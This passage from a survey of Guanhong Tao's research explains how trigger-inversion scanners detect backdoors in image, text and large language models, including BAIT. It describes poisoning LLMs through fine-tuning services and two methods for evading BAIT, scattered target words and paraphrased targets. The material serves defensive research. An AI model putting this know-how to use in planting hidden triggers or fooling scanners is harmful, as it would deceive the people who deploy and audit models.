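A better search for small triggers also finds more of them in clean models. In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024) set out to count these triggers. They downloaded 54 presumably clean models: 20 ImageNet classifiers from the official site of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning toolkit; 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers from popular public repositories; and 14 text models.

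They used 20 known backdoor attacks as a guide to where such weaknesses might be. A weakness counts if the model is accurate on ordinary inputs, one fixed transformation pushes most inputs to the target, and a person should still be able to see the original content. Nobody can compute the last condition, so they replaced it with a limit on how much the trigger may change the input. They limited the number of pixels for patches, and for colour filters and other style changes they limited the distance between the features that a separate network extracts from the original and altered pictures. An optimiser then searches for a transformation that satisfies the conditions.

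They found 315 inherent backdoors, with at least one in every model. In a standard ImageNet network, a patch covering 0.9 per cent of the picture caused 94 per cent of the 50,000 validation images to be given the same label. In a text model, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the classification of 90 per cent of film reviews.

The total depends a good deal on which triggers count. The authors accepted any trigger no larger than the planted one it imitated, and one of the imitated attacks covers half the picture with part of another. Triggers of this kind succeeded 99.95 per cent of the time on the CIFAR-10 models, which the authors concede is unsurprising. It is debatable whether a model has a weakness if it labels a picture "plane" when half of it shows part of a plane. The patch results are more worrying, because the best patch for each of the same 20 models worked on 88 per cent of pictures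 on average. WaNet's warping had almost no natural counterpart.

Older scanners found far fewer. Neural Cleanse found 24, ABS found 53, and Pixel found 65. Pixel is almost certainly Tao's two-curve method, since Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) call it DualTanh in an earlier version of the study, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*. All three scanners look only for patches, so the study's wider search accounts for much of the gap.

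The main cause seems to be the training data. Triggers built to work on three CIFAR-10 models also worked, in most cases, on more than 70 per cent of pictures in other models with different structures, where guessing would give 10 per cent. Weaknesses caused by accidents of one network's training shouldn't transfer like this. Models trained on the same photographs presumably learn the same shortcuts, much as the deer classifiers in the ABS study had all learned to detect antlers.

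### Telling planted backdoors from natural ones

All this causes false alarms in scanners. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), on which Tao was third author, had already reported the problem in TrojAI's second round. One clean model had two classes of blue octagonal sign that differed only in a small symbol at the centre. ABS found a small "trigger" that made the model classify one sign as the other, and the trigger looked like the symbol. When triggers could be as large as 3,200 pixels, ABS flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

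EX-RAY checks whether a trigger found by another scanner consists of the features that already separate the two classes. It runs pictures of both classes through the network up to a late layer, then searches for the smallest set of neurons whose values, when swapped between the classes, also swap the model's answers. Next it repeats the search with clean pictures of the first class and the same pictures carrying the trigger. If the two sets of neurons largely overlap, the trigger is natural. For the octagons, both sets would contain the neurons that respond to the central symbol. A planted purple polygon would add other neurons to the second set.

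The swap has to work in both directions because a trigger can change a picture's label either by adding features of the target class or by suppressing features of the original class. A one-way swap misses the second case.

On round 2 models with polygon triggers, ABS alone caught 254 of 276 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 218 of the 552 clean ones. With EX-RAY, it caught 198 and wrongly flagged 19. Across all the datasets, EX-RAY removed 78 to 100 per cent of false alarms and lost up to 30 per cent of the correct detections. The EX-RAY paper describes that loss as small, though it might matter to someone scanning a model for a hospital or a border checkpoint.

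When the two papers came out, K-Arm was first on the leaderboard in rounds 1 and 3, and ABS with EX-RAY was first in rounds 2 and 4. *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022), the published version of EX-RAY, reported 80 to 88 per cent accuracy on more complex attacks, compared with 50 to 70 per cent for three other scanners.

Tao worked on both EX-RAY and the later study of inherent backdoors, which take almost opposite views of natural triggers. EX-RAY, from 2021, calls them "inevitable" and treats it as unfair to blame a model for having them. The later study treats them as vulnerabilities that an attacker can use without touching the training data. Both views are reasonable because they answer different questions. EX-RAY's distinction between natural and injected triggers is needed to judge whether a supplier is dishonest. Someone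 about to put the model in a car mostly needs to know whether a sticker can fool it, and the origin of the weakness hardly matters.

### Model hardening

Tao was first author of *Model Orthogonalization*, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2022, which describes a hardening method that tries to increase the distance between every pair of classes in a model. The distance from class $i$ to class $j$ is the size of the smallest trigger that makes the model classify pictures of $i$ as $j$. If it is tiny, an attacker can easily cause that error, whether or not anyone planted a backdoor. During extra training, the method repeatedly generates new triggers against the current model, pastes them onto pictures and trains the model to give the correct labels anyway.

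Tao's CVPR paper measured how much this helps with different kinds of trigger. For a model with $n$ classes, the gain is the average relative increase over all pairs, where $\hat d$ is the distance after hardening:

$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{\hat d_{i\to j}-d_{i\to j}}{d_{i\to j}}$$

On a network that reads house numbers, hardening with the new triggers increased class distance by 152 per cent, from an average of 33 pixels to 83, while accuracy fell from 95.15 to 94.18 per cent. Hardening with Neural Cleanse triggers increased class distance by only 40 per cent and reduced accuracy more. The 152 per cent gain was measured with the new method itself, but the gain was still 121 per cent when measured with Neural Cleanse. An attack was now harder but still possible, since 83 pixels is only about 8 per cent of one of these pictures.

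Hardening a model against one kind of trigger only partly protects it against others. In the 2022 version of the inherent-backdoor study, Tao and colleagues used the Model Orthogonalization procedure to harden a CIFAR-10 model, once with patches and once with style changes, and then attacked it with several kinds of trigger. The table gives the share of images on which each attack worked.

| Attack | Before | Hardened with patches | Hardened with style changes |
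|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 95% | 27% | 82% |
| Patch that varies by picture | 75% | 11% | 53% |
| Half of another picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Colour filter | 48% | 36% | 0% |
| Sunrise style | 90% | 73% | 36% |
| *Accuracy on clean pictures* | 93.1% | 91.0% | 92.0% |

Other repair methods did worse. Fine-pruning, which deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean pictures, hardly affected inherent backdoors, which rely on neurons the model also uses for clean pictures.

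The authors' claims about hardening became more cautious. In 2022 they wrote that it "can remove" the weaknesses they had studied. By 2024 the claim was that it "might remove inherent backdoors to some extent", which fits the table better. Tao kept working on removal in the meantime. The *Guanhong Tao 0001* entry in dblp, a computer-science bibliography, lists DECK (2022), which hardens models against triggers that spread over the whole picture, and two papers on repair methods that Tao co-authored, MEDIC (2023) and UNIT (2024).

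Trigger inversion did well on early leaderboards, but later researchers have been less impressed with it. In *UNICORN*, Wang (2023), a collaborator on the inherent-backdoor study, argued that existing methods fail to generalise because each builds in assumptions about what a trigger looks like. Tao also co-wrote attacks showing that backdoors can evade inversion-based scanners.

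## Language models and the move to Utah, 2022 to 2026

### From pixels to words

Trigger inversion works on images because a pixel can change by a small amount. The optimiser makes a pixel slightly yellower, checks whether the target label has become more likely, and continues in whichever direction raises that likelihood. Words can't be adjusted in small steps like this. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses a table to replace each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. In BERT, a widely used text model, the table has about 30,000 tokens with 768 numbers each. An optimiser can adjust these numbers freely, but almost every combination it might reach matches no token.

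Liu, Shen and colleagues illustrate this in *PICCOLO*, the group's 2022 scanner for text classifiers, with a TrojAI model whose trigger was "immensity". Optimising an embedding directly gave a list of numbers that flipped the model's answer on all 20 test sentences, but the nearest real word, "lankan", flipped only a quarter of them. Optimising tokens one by one also failed, returning "im", "van" and "duty" instead of the trigger's three tokens, "im", "men" and "sity".

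PICCOLO therefore searches over whole words. It represents an unknown word as a list of probabilities, one for each of 7,000 common words, and multiplies this list by a matrix that holds the tokens of every word. The optimiser can adjust the probabilities smoothly, and the weights of a word's tokens change together. With this method, PICCOLO recovered "immensity". On the test models from round 6 of TrojAI, its accuracy was 91 per cent with the word-level search and 82 per cent without it.

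Long triggers needed a different method. One model had the trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". Three of those words were enough to set off the backdoor, but "commentator" was only 330th on PICCOLO's list of likely words, so searching for the three could mean testing about six million combinations. PICCOLO avoids this search by checking whether the model is unusually sensitive to any single likely word. It trains a simple classifier to detect whether the word is present in a sentence from the model's internal summary of that sentence. If the parts of the summary that reveal the word also push the model towards the target label, PICCOLO reports a backdoor. Across 3,839 models its AUC was around 0.9, compared with 0.70 and 0.53 for two earlier methods.

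Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, also mix all the words or tokens in the vocabulary, but concentrate on how to get from a mixture to one definite token. Each token $j$ has an adjustable weight $w_j$, and its share of the mixture is

$$\alpha_j=\frac{\exp(w_j/\lambda)}{\sum_k\exp(w_k/\lambda)}$$

The number $\lambda$ is called the temperature. If three tokens have weights 2, 1 and 0, their shares are 51, 31 and 19 per cent at a temperature of 2, but the first token has over 99 per cent at 0.2. A high temperature makes the search smooth but tends to end in a meaningless blend of tokens. Lowering the temperature makes the search settle on one token, but it then easily gets stuck on a wrong one.

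The method starts at a high temperature and halves it whenever the current mixture reliably produces the target label. If the mixture stops working, the method multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, adds random noise to the weights and tries again. A real trigger works at every temperature, so a failure shows that the search has gone wrong, a check that most optimisation problems lack.

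On 1,584 TrojAI text models, accuracy was between 90 and 98 per cent, compared with 78 to 90 per cent for the best of four rival methods. The recovered triggers could also be used to repair backdoored models. In 60 such models, further training with the triggers cut the attack success rate from about 98 per cent to 6 per cent while lowering the models' accuracy by less than two percentage points.

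Shen and colleagues also tried to defeat their own scanner by training backdoors that never produced the target label with high confidence. Against the strongest version, detection accuracy fell to between 55 and 65 per cent, close to guessing, while the trigger worked 43 to 53 per cent of the time. They conclude that such an attack is no longer effective. That conclusion seems hasty, since an attacker who can try a trigger repeatedly may accept one that works about half the time.

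Tao co-authored both papers. Like the image scanners, both methods go through the labels one at a time, which is feasible for a model with two or twenty labels but not for a chatbot, which has no list of labels.

### Why BAIT searches for the target

The target of a backdoor in a chatbot can be any text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $3\times10^{31}$ possible seven-token targets. Shen, Cheng and colleagues first tried to find the trigger and target together in *BAIT*, a 2025 paper that lists Tao's affiliation as Utah. They poisoned a model and ran four existing search methods on it, including their own dynamic bound-scaling. All four ended with a loss of around 4.5, while the true trigger and target would have given 0.1.

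BAIT searches only for the target, not the trigger. A language model writes one token at a time, predicting each from the prompt and the reply so far. An attacker who poisons the training data shows the model the same target sentence many times. The model learns to produce the target after the trigger, but it also learns to predict each word of the target from the words before it, and it can do this without the trigger.

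The paper makes this precise. Let $Q(t)$ be the average probability, over all prompts, that the model produces the $t$-th token of the target when the earlier ones are already in place. Then approximately

$$Q(t)\gtrsim\frac{\epsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\epsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m}+(1-\epsilon)\,\frac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the poisoned share of the training data, $m$ is the length of the target and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The model gives the full target with average probability $\alpha$ on poisoned examples and the full correct reply with average probability $\beta$ on clean ones. For one poisoned model with $\epsilon=0.01$, $\alpha=0.8$, $\beta=0.15$ and $m=10$, the bound is at least 0.78 at every step.

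One poisoned example in a hundred is enough because nearly all the training examples that began "We have kidnapped" were poisoned. When a reply begins this way, the model continues as if the trigger were there.

The last fraction in the formula is based on the assumption that clean replies spread their probability evenly over all the other tokens. This matters little after several words of a threat, but the argument is weakest at the start of the sentence, because many innocent replies also begin with "We". Shen and colleagues checked the bound on four models and found a good match where the backdoor was strong, though they concede that real values can fall below it.

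### How the search works

BAIT needs about 20 harmless prompts and the model's probabilities for the next token. It places each token in the vocabulary, in turn, at the start of the reply to every prompt and averages the model's predictions for what comes next. Most first tokens lead to different replies for different prompts. "Click" might lead to a sentence about national parks for one prompt and about cooking for another. But if "Click" is the first word of a target, the replies converge on the same sentence.

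Twenty prompts give a poor estimate of a token's average probability, so the simplest method, always choosing the likeliest next token, can pick the wrong one. One model in the study had the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." With 20 prompts, BAIT estimated a probability of 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have" after "We". The simplest method therefore chose "are" and produced a sentence about looking for a web developer. With 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68.

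BAIT therefore measures how uncertain each step is, using entropy, which is low when one token dominates and high when many are about equally likely. Below 0.5 it takes the likeliest token. Above 1 it abandons the sentence, because a real target should never look so uncertain. In between, it tries each of the top five tokens and looks one step further. In the kidnapping example, the best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "We have" led to "kidnapped" with 0.99, so BAIT chose "have". (The paper's entropy for this step, 0.65, is too low for the probabilities it reports, so anyone who reimplements BAIT should check these cut-offs.)

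A candidate stops at 20 tokens or when the model ends the reply. Its Q-score is the average of the estimated $Q(t)$ along the sentence, and BAIT flags the model if the best candidate scores above 0.9. In a test on ten models from each of two datasets, the simple method had AUCs of 0.7 and 0.8. Looking ahead at every step raised both to 1.0 but took nearly an hour per model, while looking ahead only at uncertain steps was just as accurate and took about ten minutes.

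### How well BAIT did

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models and six kinds of attack. Most of the models either had a composite backdoor, which needs one trigger phrase in the system prompt and another in the user's message, or were clean counterparts to models that had one. The main comparison covers 122 models, which the team trained on the Alpaca and Self-Instruct datasets.

| Models scanned | BAIT, AUC | Best of five older methods, AUC | BAIT, seconds per model |
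|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, Alpaca | 1.00 | 0.70 | 290 |
| LLaMA3-8B, Alpaca | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1,013 |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca | 1.00 | 0.80 | 357 |
| Gemma-7B, Alpaca | 0.95 | 0.85 | 2,395 |
| LLaMA2-7B, Self-Instruct | 1.00 | 0.50 | 268 |
| LLaMA3-8B, Self-Instruct | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1,346 |
| Mistral-7B, Self-Instruct | 0.90 | 0.70 | 315 |
| LLaMA2-7B, TrojAI | 1.00 | 0.67 | 369 |

At the 0.9 threshold, the paper's figures imply only two mistakes in all 122 models, one missed backdoor and one false alarm. This is a very good result, but the comparison with the five older methods was weak. They were not designed for unknown targets, and the researchers ran them with the same joint search for trigger and target that had already failed in the paper's first experiment. Dynamic bound-scaling had the best average AUC of the five, at 0.64.

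BAIT also correctly classified 20 larger models, including some with 70 billion parameters. It easily separated backdoored models from clean ones for four newer attacks, with one model of each kind per attack. The clean models scored between 0.23 and 0.57, and the backdoored models scored between 0.91 and 0.94, only just above the threshold.

Because BAIT doesn't need a model's weights, the researchers could also test it on closed models. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant backdoors in three of the company's models, with 20 poisoned examples each. BAIT flagged all three and recovered two targets word for word, one of them a command to delete a database. It recovered the third target, "Micheal! He is the best!", only in part, returning "Micheal's impeachment is the best!"

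### Where BAIT fails

The BAIT paper lists several limitations. BAIT has to try every token in the vocabulary as a first token, so it is slow on newer models with large vocabularies. Scanning Gemma, which has 256,000 tokens, took about eight times as long as scanning LLaMA2, which has 32,000. The study mainly covers backdoors that an attacker adds during fine-tuning and that produce the same reply to every prompt.

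They also tested two ways to evade BAIT. In the first, the attacker scatters words from the target through harmless replies, so that the model stops associating each word with the next. When the attacker poisoned 20 per cent of the training data and doctored another 20 per cent in this way, the Q-score fell to 0.89, just under the threshold, and the trigger still worked 91 per cent of the time. But the model's score on ordinary prompts fell by a third, and it produced the target without the trigger on 9 per cent of prompts, which a user would probably notice.

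The second attack takes fewer resources and trains the model on 10 or 20 paraphrases of the target instead of one fixed sentence. With a tenth of the data poisoned, the Q-scores were 0.84 and 0.53, both too low for BAIT to flag, and the trigger worked about half the time. Shen and colleagues consider this less harmful, much as the 2022 paper had dismissed its half-working backdoors. For propaganda, though, a 50 per cent success rate may be enough. When they doubled the poisoned share, the attack worked on more than 90 per cent of prompts and BAIT detected it.

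Backdoors may be harder to detect in models that write code. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out that BAIT assumes the first token of the target is enough to make a backdoored model produce the rest, whatever the prompt. But insecure code has to fit the program around it, so the target can vary from one prompt to the next.

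Later scanners have gone back to searching for the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) found that poisoned models can often be made to leak whole training examples, including the trigger, which leaves far fewer candidates to search.

The Purdue group also went back to studying triggers, without Tao. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, a spotlight paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to guess its own trigger, rewarding guesses that make it misbehave. The method works for backdoors with no fixed reply, such as one that makes a model comply with any harmful request, but the defender has to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for. A filter built on the recovered triggers detected them with an average accuracy of 95.6 per cent.

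### Research at Utah

Tao started working on large language models before leaving Purdue. dblp lists Tao as third author of a December 2023 paper on coercing these models into giving up knowledge. The paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. In January 2024 Tao was first author of *Opening A Pandora's Box*, about custom GPTs, the chatbots that users can configure on top of OpenAI's models.

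The move shows more clearly in Tao's collaborators and subjects. dblp lists four new papers by Tao from between November 2024 and March 2025, none with Zhang and none with the word "backdoor" in the title. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, with Shih-Chieh Dai and Jun Xu, examines whether language models can write secure code. *PromptGuard*, on which Tao was fourth of ten authors, uses a soft prompt to moderate unsafe content in image generators. A soft prompt is a set of embeddings that an optimiser has tuned directly and that need not match any real words. Such embeddings are a problem in trigger inversion, but *PromptGuard* relies on them.

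The other two papers are about attacks, one that exploits watermarks meant to protect data from unauthorised use in image generators, and one on behaviour-cloning policies, which are programs that learn to act by imitating demonstrations. Dai worked on the watermark paper and the code study, and Tao is the last author on both, a position computer scientists usually give to the senior researcher.

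Tao also teaches a course called Machine Learning Security. Students must have passed courses in data analysis and software practice, according to the University of Utah's *Course Syllabus* (2025), which fits Tao's view of AI as a kind of software. Shen gave guest lectures in the course in October 2024 and October 2025. Tao's lecture slides, *Large Language Model Security*, cover backdoors and jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. The main examples are BAIT and the coercion paper.

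### Tao's public statement on AI safety

Tao's clearest public explanation for doing this work is in a Future of Life Institute profile. Asked "Why do you care about AI Existential Safety?", Tao answers that AI is entering critical systems and that developers must validate and verify it, as they do conventional software, to prevent "malicious manipulation and catastrophic consequences". Tao says the goal is to help system providers and individual users counteract attacks, and lists the security and privacy of language-model agents among several interests.

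The comparison with software is reasonable, but validating a program normally means checking it against a specification, and AI models often don't have one. Tao's study of inherent backdoors had this problem, and had to use limits on how much a trigger could change the input in place of human judgement.

The statement is only a few sentences long, and the danger it describes most clearly is an attacker manipulating a system. Tao does not say what the catastrophic consequences might be or how soon they might come. The answers also do not mention regulation or the possibility that an AI system could escape human control without an attacker, so they do not show what Tao thinks about either.
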